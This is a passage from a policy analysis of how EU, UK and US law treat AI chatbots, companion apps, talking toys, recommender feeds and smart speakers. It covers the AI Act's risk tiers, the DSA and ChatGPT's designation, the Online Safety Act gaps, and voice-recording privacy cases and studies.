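Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test and document their systems, and monitor them after release. One way a system can qualify as high-risk is by having a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Most providers of these systems assess their own compliance before release, and the main exception is for some biometric systems. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, supported the Act's general approach but wanted stronger safeguards around these self-assessments.

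Consumer AI services seldom appear on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but emotion recognition does. The Act defines it as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. A companion app that detects sadness in a user's voice could be high-risk, while one that detects it in typed messages would not be, even if it used the information in the same way.

The other route to the high-risk tier is through product-safety law, which can put two copies of the same chatbot in different tiers. Suppose a company offers a chatbot on a website and also puts it in a doll. None of the product laws listed in the Act covers an ordinary chat website, so that copy stays in the disclosure tier. The list does include toy-safety law, so the doll's chatbot becomes high-risk if it is a safety component of the toy and the toy needs a third-party conformity assessment, an independent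 check that the toy meets legal requirements.

A safety component is a part meant to prevent or reduce danger, or one whose failure would endanger people or property. A filter that stops a talking doll from suggesting dangerous games would probably qualify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) gives a music recommendation system in a connected toy as an example of something that does not qualify, because its failure would hurt nobody. The draft treats incorrect outputs as possible malfunctions and psychological trauma as harm to health. A doll that might tell a child to swallow a battery could therefore be high-risk if the danger were more than theoretical.

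This definition fits accidents better than harmful designs. If a doll pleads with a child not to put it away because its maker programmed it to, nothing has obviously failed. The Act also covers AI systems that are themselves regulated products, and someone could argue that the whole doll is such a system. That argument would remove the need to show that a component is dangerous, but it is unclear whether a court would accept it.

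High-risk status does not guarantee an independent examination either. Toy law lets a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards (official European technical standards). The draft guidelines still treat such a toy as high-risk. The manufacturer can still assess the toy itself, but only if it also follows standards or official specifications that cover the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

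Another listed law, on radio equipment, covers smart speakers, but they rarely count as high-risk. The European Commission expects most smart home appliances to fall outside the definition of a safety component because their faults cause only inconvenience. A speaker that needs an independent check only because of radio interference is not high-risk on that basis.

### Duties to disclose AI

Article 50 requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to ensure that those people know they are dealing with AI, at the latest when the interaction begins. The duty does not apply if the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list voice assistants, chatbots, AI companions and robotic pets as covered. If children may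 use the system, they must be able to understand the notice. The guidelines are final, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

Recommender systems fall outside this duty because the European Commission does not regard choosing videos as direct interaction. Some of the videos may still carry labels, because providers of generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can detect, and organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them. A platform that only hosts other people's videos has neither duty, though the guidelines encourage it to preserve the labels. Breaching these marking duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

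Disclosure helps against impersonation, for instance when a caller sounds human. It does much less for someone who already knows that a companion is artificial, as Helberger and colleagues expected.

A feed's ranking system belongs to the last tier, which has no specific duties. The bans still apply, and so does a general duty to support staff in learning about AI. Other EU laws also apply, including the Digital Services Act.

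### The model and the service built on it

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, separately from the services that use them. For example, OpenAI is responsible for both its GPT models and ChatGPT. A small company that licenses a model for its companion app is normally responsible only for the app.

Model providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks, which the Act calls systemic, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers can use a voluntary code to show compliance, and the code includes harmful manipulation among the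 systemic risks.

These duties may make the underlying model safer, but they are not a check of each service built on it. The companion's character, memory settings and replies to farewells may all come from a company that had no part in training the model. The disclosure duty, by contrast, applies to the app, and the European Commission only encourages model providers to build in features that help with disclosure.

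### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's timetable. The regulation records that the European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and that the Council, which represents national governments, took its decision on 29 June, completing the adoption. The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) confirms the second date. The *AI Act* timeline from the Parliament's research service gives the adoption date as 29 May, but "May" is probably a slip for "June". The regulation came into force on 27 July.

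| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties and most other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material; machine-readable marking for generative systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
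| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, including toys |

The amendments delayed the Annex III requirements by sixteen months and the product requirements by twelve. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management.

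If a company sells the first unit of a high-risk toy before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that toy without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This exemption is hard to apply to toys with chatbots, because an authority would have to decide whether replacing the language model remotely was a significant change.

The Omnibus also makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the sole supervisor of AI in the largest online platforms and of many AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The Office therefore supervises ChatGPT, while national authorities normally supervise toys and companion apps built on licensed models. The Office can inspect premises and demand access to systems, but the Act gives it little to enforce on video feeds beyond the bans.

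### Low stakes and large numbers

Supporters of use-based tiers want to avoid burdening harmless software. Mökander and colleagues note that the proposed Act defined AI so broadly that identical duties for every system would have imposed costs without any benefit. A recipe assistant does not need the same risk file as software that selects job candidates. A provider also knows the intended use before release but can only guess how many people will sign up. Some critics think even the present high-risk tier is too demanding. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Omnibus postponed excessive requirements when it should have corrected them.

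The objection is that a low-stakes use can cause great harm in total. Suppose a recruitment tool assesses 20,000 people a year and wrongly rejects 1% of them, or 200. A general chatbot with 200 million users gives dangerous medical advice to 2,000 of them at the error rate assumed earlier, one user in 100,000. The Act classes the recruitment tool as high-risk but not the chatbot, although the chatbot harms ten times as many people and some of them could die.

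Defenders of the tiers can fairly argue that the chatbot also gives good advice to people who cannot reach a doctor, and that duties written for one narrow use suit a general service badly. These are reasons to measure the benefits and harms, which the disclosure tier does not require, and to design different duties.

The objection is weaker when each person loses very little. If 200 million people each spend an unwanted minute on an app every day, together they lose about 3.3 million hours a day. Most people would still rather lose the minute than a job, and it is debatable whether many small losses add up to a serious one. The Act leaves some room to argue that they do, because its ban on manipulation covers significant harm to a "group of persons". Its ban on exploiting vulnerabilities does not include that wording.

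Legislators did consider the number of users. When the Commission proposes new high-risk uses, it must consider how widely a system is used, but it can add uses only within the eight existing areas, which do not include companionship or entertainment. In 2023, the Parliament voted to add the recommender systems of very large social media platforms to the high-risk list, but the final Act left them out. The Omnibus cites the largest platforms' potential for "complex and large societal harms", but only to justify central supervision.

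Intended use is a reasonable guide to how badly one mistake could hurt someone, but not to how many people a mistake will reach. Requiring providers with more than a certain number of users to monitor and report harm would fill part of this gap while sparing small providers. The EU's Digital Services Act already sets a threshold of this kind for online platforms and search engines.

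## Platforms and search engines

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022, regulates intermediary services, which transmit, store or help people find information supplied by others. The DSA sorts these services by what they do with information and how many people use them, whereas the AI Act sorts systems mainly by intended purpose.

### Definitions and the 45 million threshold

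The EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), defines an online platform as a service that stores information at a user's request and disseminates it to the public, meaning a potentially unlimited number of people. It defines an online search engine as a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" by keyword, voice or other input, and returns results in any format.

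A platform or search engine becomes "very large" when it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and the European Commission designates it. Companies count their own users and publish the figure every six months. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the Commission publishes these figures without endorsing the method used to calculate them. The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company of its designation. The Commission withdraws the status if the service stays below the threshold for a full year. By the end of August 2026, 28 services had this status.

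A short-video feed is clearly part of a platform, since users upload clips that the service shows to strangers. A general chatbot doesn't publish what its users type, so the DSA's stricter duties usually apply to it only if it qualifies as a search engine. Most companion apps and talking toys fit neither definition. A companion app may count as a platform if users publish characters for others to talk to, but with five million European users it would be far below the threshold, even if each user talked to it for three hours a day.

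### Ranking disclosure and the unprofiled feed

Article 27 requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. They must name the most significant criteria and give reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch between them from the feed itself. The law firm Freshfields notes that a platform need not list every parameter or reveal how it weights each one.

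Those weights can decide what people see. In the invented example of the knife lesson and the car-park quarrel, a slightly higher weight on the user's ratings put the lesson first. The company could publish the same description with either weight, naming predicted watch time and ratings as its main parameters. From that description, a user could learn what kind of system she was using, but not why it was showing her the quarrel.

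Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large services to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their interests. A video platform could comply by offering a feed that shows everyone in a country the same popular clips. The first designated services had to comply from 25 August 2023, and Pershan's *No Perfect Solution to Platform Profiling Under Digital Services Act* reports that they announced changes as the date approached.

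The profiled feed can remain the default. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ruled for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and ordered Meta to stop switching Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram back to the profiled feed after they had chosen an unprofiled one.

The DSA does not require platforms to publish how many people choose the unprofiled feed, and there appears to be no public measurement. The closest figure comes from Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, in which about a quarter of the American participants already used the chronological feed. That feed shows posts from accounts a person follows, and the participants were volunteers, so the figure is weak evidence of what Europeans choose on TikTok. Even if many people chose the unprofiled feed, they would not necessarily see better content, since the chronological feed that Guess and colleagues tested increased the amount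 of untrustworthy material people saw.

### The systemic-risk duty

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require very large platforms and search engines to assess and mitigate the systemic risks that arise from how they design and run their services and how people use them. These risks include the spread of illegal content, damage to fundamental rights or elections, and harm to minors or to people's physical and mental well-being. Companies must repeat the assessment every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Their mitigation measures must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and can include changing their ranking systems. Independent auditors check compliance every year, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

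The DSA's duty to assess risks avoids a difficulty with the AI Act's ban on manipulation, which requires evidence that significant harm is at least reasonably likely. Under the DSA, the Commission can act because a company analysed a foreseeable risk badly, without tracing an injury to a particular user. The duty also covers lawful content. The required assessment before a launch comes close to prior oversight, but the company writes it and can launch without anyone's approval.

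Because companies assess themselves, they can describe a risk every year and still do little about it. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), for example, the European Commission alleges that the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports, even though the company had identified it. Meta can still contest the allegation.

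### Enforcement so far

The Commission opens formal proceedings, investigates, and sends the company preliminary findings. The company can then examine the file and reply before the Commission decides whether the company broke the law.

| Date | Company | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | X | Advertising archive and other breaches | €120 million fine |
| 6 February 2026 | TikTok | Infinite scroll and other addictive design | Preliminary findings |
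| 28 May 2026 | Temu | Assessment of risks from illegal products | €200 million fine |
| July 2026 | TikTok | Protection of minors' accounts | Preliminary findings |
| 10 July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design on Instagram and Facebook | Preliminary findings |
| 20 July 2026 | AliExpress | Sale of illegal and counterfeit goods | €550 million fine |
| 6 November 2026 | TikTok | Repetitive recommendations in its main feed | Preliminary findings |
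| 3 December 2026 | Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary findings |

The three fines total €870 million, but none is for how a feed ranks content. The Temu fine does show that the Commission will penalise a poor risk assessment. It came ten months after the preliminary findings and two years after Temu's designation. The DSA sets no deadline for these cases, but at Temu's pace, a decision on TikTok's recommendations would come in about September 2027.

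Some cases end without a fine. In November 2026, the European Commission accepted promises from Meta to make it easier to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Enforcement also faces political pressure. Hajdari (2026) reports that the Trump administration has threatened retaliation against countries whose digital rules target American firms (*EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*).

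The addictive-design cases concern features around the feed. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission believes TikTok's infinite scroll can put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". Five months later, the Commission told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face a fine (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*).

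The November case concerns the ranking itself. The European Commission complains in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (2026) that the feed responds to interest in a subject by recommending more of it, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission calls the result a "rabbit hole". *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Officials argued that such videos can seem harmless one at a time but become damaging when someone sees hundreds.

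The investigators obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They concluded that TikTok's methods for varying the feed were ineffective because refreshing it helped only briefly and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. TikTok had noticed some of these problems in its own risk assessments but, in the Commission's view, had not analysed them properly. The Commission wants recommendations to depend on what users say they want, not on signals such as how long they watch.

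Officials said they had not needed the exact algorithm, which suggests that regulators can sometimes investigate a service without full access to its workings by testing it from outside and demanding documents. The officials kept the specific tests secret so that platforms could not game them. TikTok can examine the evidence, but independent researchers cannot yet judge how well it supports the claim that repetition damages mental health.

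TikTok may hold better evidence. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, which found that TikTok had made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His case alone cannot show whether the feed caused his death, but comparing the control group with other users might show what effect the changes had.

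Even a finding against TikTok would not settle what other platforms have to do. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) argues for binding design rules instead of repairs to one platform at a time. The Commission proposed one such rule in its September 2026 KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. A regulator could check compliance with that rule more easily than it could decide whether a company's measures were "reasonable".

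National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement against services below the 45 million-user threshold. PPC Land reports that Germany's coordinator acted on 1.3% of the complaints it received in its first year. This does not prove neglect, since some of the other complaints may have been unfounded or outside its powers. Still, the figure gives users of smaller platforms little reason to expect action.

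### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the first chatbot to receive that status. Vermeulen and Lemoine, who wrote *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), had explored this option three years earlier, when ChatGPT was about to gain web access that would let its users search, in principle, all websites. From 2024, OpenAI and the Commission treated ChatGPT as subject to the DSA's general duties for search engines.

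The number of users then rose well past the threshold. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports that in October 2025 OpenAI announced a figure of 120 million monthly users in the EU. For the six months to March 2026, OpenAI reported an average of 159.1 million people using ChatGPT's search function. Google Search had 364 million users and Microsoft's Bing 119 million.

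The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it sometimes looks up web pages and bases its answer on them, and sometimes answers without consulting the web. A Commission source told Agence Europe that ChatGPT resembles a search engine because it can direct people to a website if they ask. The source added that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is.

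Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, points out that search duties now apply to a system that generates answers as well as retrieving pages. A search engine's risk assessment can cover which sites rank near the top, but a chatbot's would also have to cover whether fluent summaries misstate those sites and what answers the model generates without retrieving any pages.

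Suppose a man asks ChatGPT for a pharmacy's opening hours, and it looks them up. He then asks whether he can take two medicines together, and it answers without searching. Afterwards he spends an hour writing to it about his divorce. The first exchange is clearly a search. Whether OpenAI must assess the risks of the other two depends largely on Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers a designated service and its "related systems".

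Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating ordinary conversation with ChatGPT as a related system. The designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and Search Engine Journal also reads it as applying to ChatGPT itself, although the user count covers only search. The risks that OpenAI must assess include harm to mental well-being, which is more likely to come from an hour-long conversation about a divorce than from a search for a pharmacy's opening hours.

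The DSA can also be read more narrowly. It applies only to intermediary services, and a model that writes its own reply is not obviously passing on anyone else's information. The Commission also based earlier designations on particular features. It designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because 51.7 million people used Channels, its public broadcasting feature, and designated Snapchat for its social network rather than its messaging.

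The broader reading seems more workable, because the same model writes both kinds of answer, often within one conversation. But the wording is ambiguous, and OpenAI could ask the EU's courts to decide. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that even under the narrower reading, the Commission could examine how the model's training and design affect the information people receive. That would cover much of the second exchange, but perhaps not the third.

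ChatGPT's classification as a search engine also exempts it from some duties. Articles 25, 27 and 28, which cover manipulative interfaces, ranking disclosure and the protection of minors, apply by their wording only to online platforms. PPC Land treats Article 28's ban on profiling minors for advertising as applying to all three newly designated services, but Article 28 does not mention search engines. OpenAI will still have to consider minors in its risk assessment, along with its advertising system, which it began extending to Europe in August. It must also publish an archive of the advertisements.

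The new duties almost certainly begin at the end of December 2026, though accounts of the designation differ. Hajdari and Stanciuc say that OpenAI had until the end of November, while PPC Land gives the end of December. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* and the law firm Burges Salmon both say "by January 2027". The four-month period from 31 August ends on 31 December, and the Commission counted the same way in 2023, when designations on 25 April led to duties from 25 August. OpenAI's first risk assessment under the stricter rules is therefore not yet due.

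Burges Salmon expects providers of other assistants with live web search to study the decision closely. They would need 45 million EU users of their own before the same duties applied.

### Standalone chatbots under the UK Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 also grew out of concern about social media and search. It mainly covers services on which people can encounter content from other users, and services that search websites or databases. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. The Act covers chatbots that search the internet or let users share the chatbot's output with others. A chatbot that does neither is outside these categories, because its replies don't come from other users or websites.

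The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) acknowledges that two chatbots posing a similar risk can have different protections. If two apps give a teenager the same illegal encouragement to harm herself, but only one has a web-search function, only that app's provider has duties under the Act. A provider could leave the Act's scope by removing search, although that might make the app's answers less accurate.

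In both the UK and the EU, it mattered legally whether people used the Grok chatbot inside a social network or on its own. In 2026, Ofcom investigated X over sexualised images made with Grok, but it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. The European Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems on 26 January 2026, which it had a basis to do because X is classed as a very large platform.

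The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) has since given the government power to close the gap. On 8 December 2026, the government opened a consultation on which services the new rules should cover and what providers should have to do. It is considering whether to include image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year.

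Under the planned rules, providers will have to assess and reduce the risk that their chatbots generate illegal material. Ofcom will be able to fine those that don't up to £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The 10% limit is higher than the DSA's 6%, but the planned duties are narrower. They cover illegal material such as child sexual abuse images and encouragement of suicide, while the DSA's systemic-risk duty also covers lawful designs that may damage well-being. A companion app that made users feel guilty for leaving, or a chatbot that gave bad medical advice, would usually not generate illegal material.

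Many of the people affected are young. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of adults use them too, and that both groups turn to chatbots for companionship. Bringing a service into scope may take time to have an effect. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), the chair cited an Ofcom report on the children's duties that already apply to other services, which found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties came into force. Nine months is a short time to redesign large services, but the result is a reason not to rely on wider coverage alone.

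### Voice assistants

A smart speaker that sets a timer or switches off a lamp does not publish anyone's posts, so it is not a platform under the DSA or a user-to-user service under the UK Act. Its status is less clear when it answers a question by searching the web. The DSA's definition of a search engine includes a "voice request" and results in any format, so it could cover a speaker that reads out an answer from a website. The UK Act could also cover this function.

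The DSA's strictest duties have not applied to voice assistants in their own right. The only designated very large search engines are Google Search, Bing and ChatGPT. Another assistant could be designated only if at least 45 million people in the EU used its web search each month. Requests to play music or turn on a light would not count. An assistant that draws on a designated search engine might qualify as one of its related systems, but that argument is as unsettled as the one about ChatGPT's conversations. In the UK, the consultation's reference to tools that act on a user's behalf could lead to rules for assistants, though again only on illegal content.

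Another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, which aims to keep markets open to competitors, does name virtual assistants. It lists them among the "core platform services" for which the Commission can designate a company as a gatekeeper. The law presumes that a service is important enough to qualify if it has 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and the company must also meet a financial threshold. In September 2023, the Commission designated 22 services, including Amazon's marketplace, Apple's iOS and Google Search, from six companies, but no assistants. In 2024 it added two more services, Apple's iPadOS and Booking.com, and it appears to have designated no assistants since.

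Vermeulen and Lemoine think that ChatGPT could eventually come under the Digital Markets Act as a search engine, because the law does not list generative AI as a separate category. Designation would bring duties such as not favouring the company's own services in rankings. Designating an assistant like Alexa could make it easier for owners to choose a rival music service or shop, but it would not require Amazon to check whether the speaker gives safe medical answers or records people by mistake.

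## Consent to recording, and the duty of loyalty proposed in its place

When a smart speaker records people by mistake, the most important rules come from privacy law. These rules can apply to all five example services because each collects personal data, so a provider cannot avoid them by arguing about whether it runs a platform or a search engine. But privacy law relies heavily on people's consent to what a company does with their data, and in a home with a shared speaker it is often unclear who has consented to what.

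### How privacy law applies to assistants

The United States has no general federal privacy statute for consumer services, and companies rely on notice and consent. The provider publishes a policy describing what it collects and why, and people who accept the policy or keep using the service usually count as having agreed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act when a company breaks its own promises or treats data unfairly. Profiling people for advertising is generally lawful on these terms, although many states let residents opt out.

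Wiretap laws are older and stricter. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) explains that the federal Wiretap Act generally permits a recording if one party consents, unless the purpose is to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. California requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation. Suppose two friends are talking in a kitchen when a smart speaker wrongly detects its wake word and transmits ten seconds of their conversation. To defend itself, the company would have to argue that the friends had consented earlier, that the conversation was not confidential, or that the recording was accidental, since both laws cover only intentional recording.

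The Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule applies to services aimed at children under 13 and providers that know a user is under 13. Both must explain their data practices to parents and get verifiable consent before collecting a child's data. Parents can demand deletion, and providers may keep the data only as long as reasonably necessary for the original purpose. Amendments that companies had to follow by April 2026 extended the rule to voiceprints, which identify people by the sound of their voice. A service can still answer a child's spoken request without asking the parents first if it uses the recording only for that purpose and deletes it immediately.

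In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have one of six lawful bases for using personal data. The provider of a smart speaker can usually rely on its contract with the owner as the basis for using data to answer the owner's questions. To train new models or build an advertising profile, it needs a different basis, normally consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not override. Consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and silence does not count as consent.

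The GDPR also protects people who have never opened an account, such as guests. Its main duties fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. For an assistant, that could be the speaker's maker, the developer of an app that runs on it, or both. In an article summarised by The Regulatory Review, Jurriaan van Mil and João Pedro Quintais argue that court rulings and official guidance have made the test for identifying the controller ambiguous. They warn that a broad definition can weaken protection by spreading responsibility among too many parties.

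### What the main US cases achieved

In 2023, the US government accused Amazon of breaking the children's privacy rule with Alexa. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, and the FTC alleged that Amazon had programmed the assistant to keep their recordings forever. When parents asked for deletion, the complaint said, Amazon removed files from some databases but kept transcripts linked to the child's account. The complaint also covered adults, alleging that 30,000 employees had access to users' recordings for at least a year and that many had no work reason to listen.

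Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, about $31 for each child with a profile. According to the Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, Amazon must also delete child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep them, and must not mislead customers about retention or deletion. The FTC adds that Amazon may not use voice data to build or improve products after a customer has asked for it to be deleted. That restriction may matter more than the penalty, because recordings of children are valuable for training speech recognition.

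Amazon replied that it had discussed its approach with the FTC before launching the children's service, and that it required parental consent. But consent did not solve the problem the FTC described, because parents who pressed "delete" could not see that a transcript remained. Enforcement was also slow. EPIC's *FTC Announces $25 Million Fine Against Amazon for Kids' Privacy Violations* (2023) notes that advocacy groups had asked in 2019 for an investigation.

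Apple's case began in the same year, after a contractor told the *Guardian* about listening to Siri recordings. Users sued, and Apple agreed to pay $95 million and delete recordings from before October 2019. According to Claim Depot's *Apple Siri $95 Million Privacy Class Action Settlement*, an appeal ended in November 2025 and payments were due in January 2026. Open Class Actions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You* puts the average payment at about $8 per device.

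To claim, people had to swear that they owned a device with Siri enabled and that it had activated during a private conversation. A visitor could not claim for a recording of their voice that someone else's speaker sent to Apple.

The Google Assistant case took seven years. Rijo (2026), in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, reports that a federal judge approved the $68 million settlement on 13 October 2026. The plaintiffs alleged that Google's devices recorded people who had not said "Hey Google" and that Google sent recordings to outside contractors. About 1.49 million people filed claims. Device buyers can expect roughly $18 to $56 each, and people whose conversations Assistant recorded by mistake can expect about $2 to $10. The lawyers receive about $22.7 million plus $1 million in costs.

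The difference between the two groups reflects an earlier ruling. In 2022, the judge allowed buyers to sue as a group for breach of contract and unfair competition, but refused to let users sue as a group over mistaken recordings or over human reviewers listening to them. As a result, the users had a weaker bargaining position than the buyers, even though their privacy complaint was the most direct.

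Apple and Google users had also complained of ads that seemed to be based on their private conversations. TechRepublic's *Google to Pay $68M in Privacy Lawsuit Over Recorded Conversations* reports that Google denied using recordings for advertising in the way the plaintiffs described. Because the cases settled, no court decided who was right.

### Measurements of false wakes and advertising

Researchers have tested both parts of the complaint. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) measured how often speakers activate without their wake word. They played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows to speakers running Amazon, Google, Apple and Microsoft assistants, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. They filmed the lights that signal an activation and compared the footage with the shows' subtitles, the speakers' internet traffic and, for Amazon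 and Google, the companies' own logs.

The highest rate was 0.95 false wakes an hour, so a television playing for four hours a day could cause nearly four a day. Most were short, but on some devices one in ten lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to capture a sensitive remark. Most false wakes appeared in fewer than a quarter of the repeated tests, so an owner could not prevent them by learning which words to avoid.

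The companies' logs matched the camera in more than 96% of cases. In four cases the camera showed an activation that was missing from the log, and in three of those the speaker's network traffic suggested it had sent audio. Dubois and colleagues did not consider secret recording a significant risk. Their results suggest that the owner of an Amazon or Google speaker could find nearly every false wake in the log, but guests have no access to the owner's account.

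These tests date from November 2019 to February 2020. Manufacturers have since replaced the speakers and their detection software, so the rates apply to an older generation of devices. Television dialogue also differs from family conversation.

In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2022), Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues tested whether using Alexa affects advertising. They set up nine Echo speakers, each with its own Amazon account and an invented interest such as fashion, pets or dating. They installed the 50 most-reviewed Alexa apps for that interest on each speaker and spoke sample commands to the apps. A tenth account, the control, had an Echo but no apps. They then visited the same websites from all ten accounts and recorded how much advertisers bid to show each account an advertisement.

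Installing the apps had no clear effect on bids, but talking to them raised bids. The median bid for the pet lover account was about 16 cents per thousand views, compared with 3 cents for the control. Eight of the nine accounts had median bids at least twice the control's, and for six accounts the overall difference was statistically significant. The researchers also report bids up to 30 times higher, but that figure compares the highest bids for the health and fitness account with the control's average, and that account's bids were not significantly higher overall.

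When the researchers requested the data Amazon held on the accounts, the files for three of them listed advertising interests, such as beauty products for the fashion account. The evidence pointed to Amazon using records of which apps the researchers had used, not the sound of their voices. The researchers gave their commands deliberately, so the experiment does not show that Amazon listened to private conversations to choose advertisements.

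Amazon's public explanations had not clearly described this use of Alexa data. After the researchers released their findings, the company updated its explanations to say that it uses Alexa interactions to target advertising. But in March 2025, Amazon withdrew a setting that had let owners of some Echo models convert speech to text on the device without sending the recording to the cloud. Newer assistants also hold longer conversations, so one session can contain far more about a person than a request for a song.

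### When accepting the terms ends the case

Better disclosure can make a lawsuit harder to win, because a company that has described a practice can argue that its users agreed to it. MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026) reports on a Californian who claimed Meta had collected his voiceprint during a Messenger call. On 15 September 2026, Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case because the man had consented by accepting Meta's terms of service.

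Users may not need to click on anything to consent. In April, another judge in the same federal court, the Northern District of California, had dismissed a claim that food banks' websites passed visitors' personal data to Meta. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Data Privacy Class Lawsuit Over Food Bank Sites* (2026), the judge held that people with Facebook and Instagram accounts agree to Meta's privacy policy by continuing to use them. Inside Class Actions' *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* (2026) explains that the court also found the plaintiffs had not shown a concrete injury.

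Proof of injury was also the obstacle in a July ruling on Google's Gemini assistant. The plaintiffs said Google had switched Gemini on by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, where it could analyse private messages. Bleicher and Landis report that the judge dismissed the complaint because it did not identify any personal information that Gemini had accessed. The plaintiffs have since amended the complaint. Courts have good reason to reject speculative claims, but here the company holds the record of what its assistant accessed, and users cannot demand to see it unless their lawsuit gets past the first stage.

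Illinois shows that a differently written law can produce a different result. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to inform people and get their consent before collecting voiceprints. The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit* (2026) reports damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Because the statute sets the sum, a plaintiff does not have to prove a financial loss. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that a judge let an Illinois woman's claims against Meta continue because the two sides still disputed whether the company had obtained her recordings in a form that could identify her. According to MediaPost, that ruling came in June 2026, less than three months before Meta won the California case.

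### Why consent fails in a shared home

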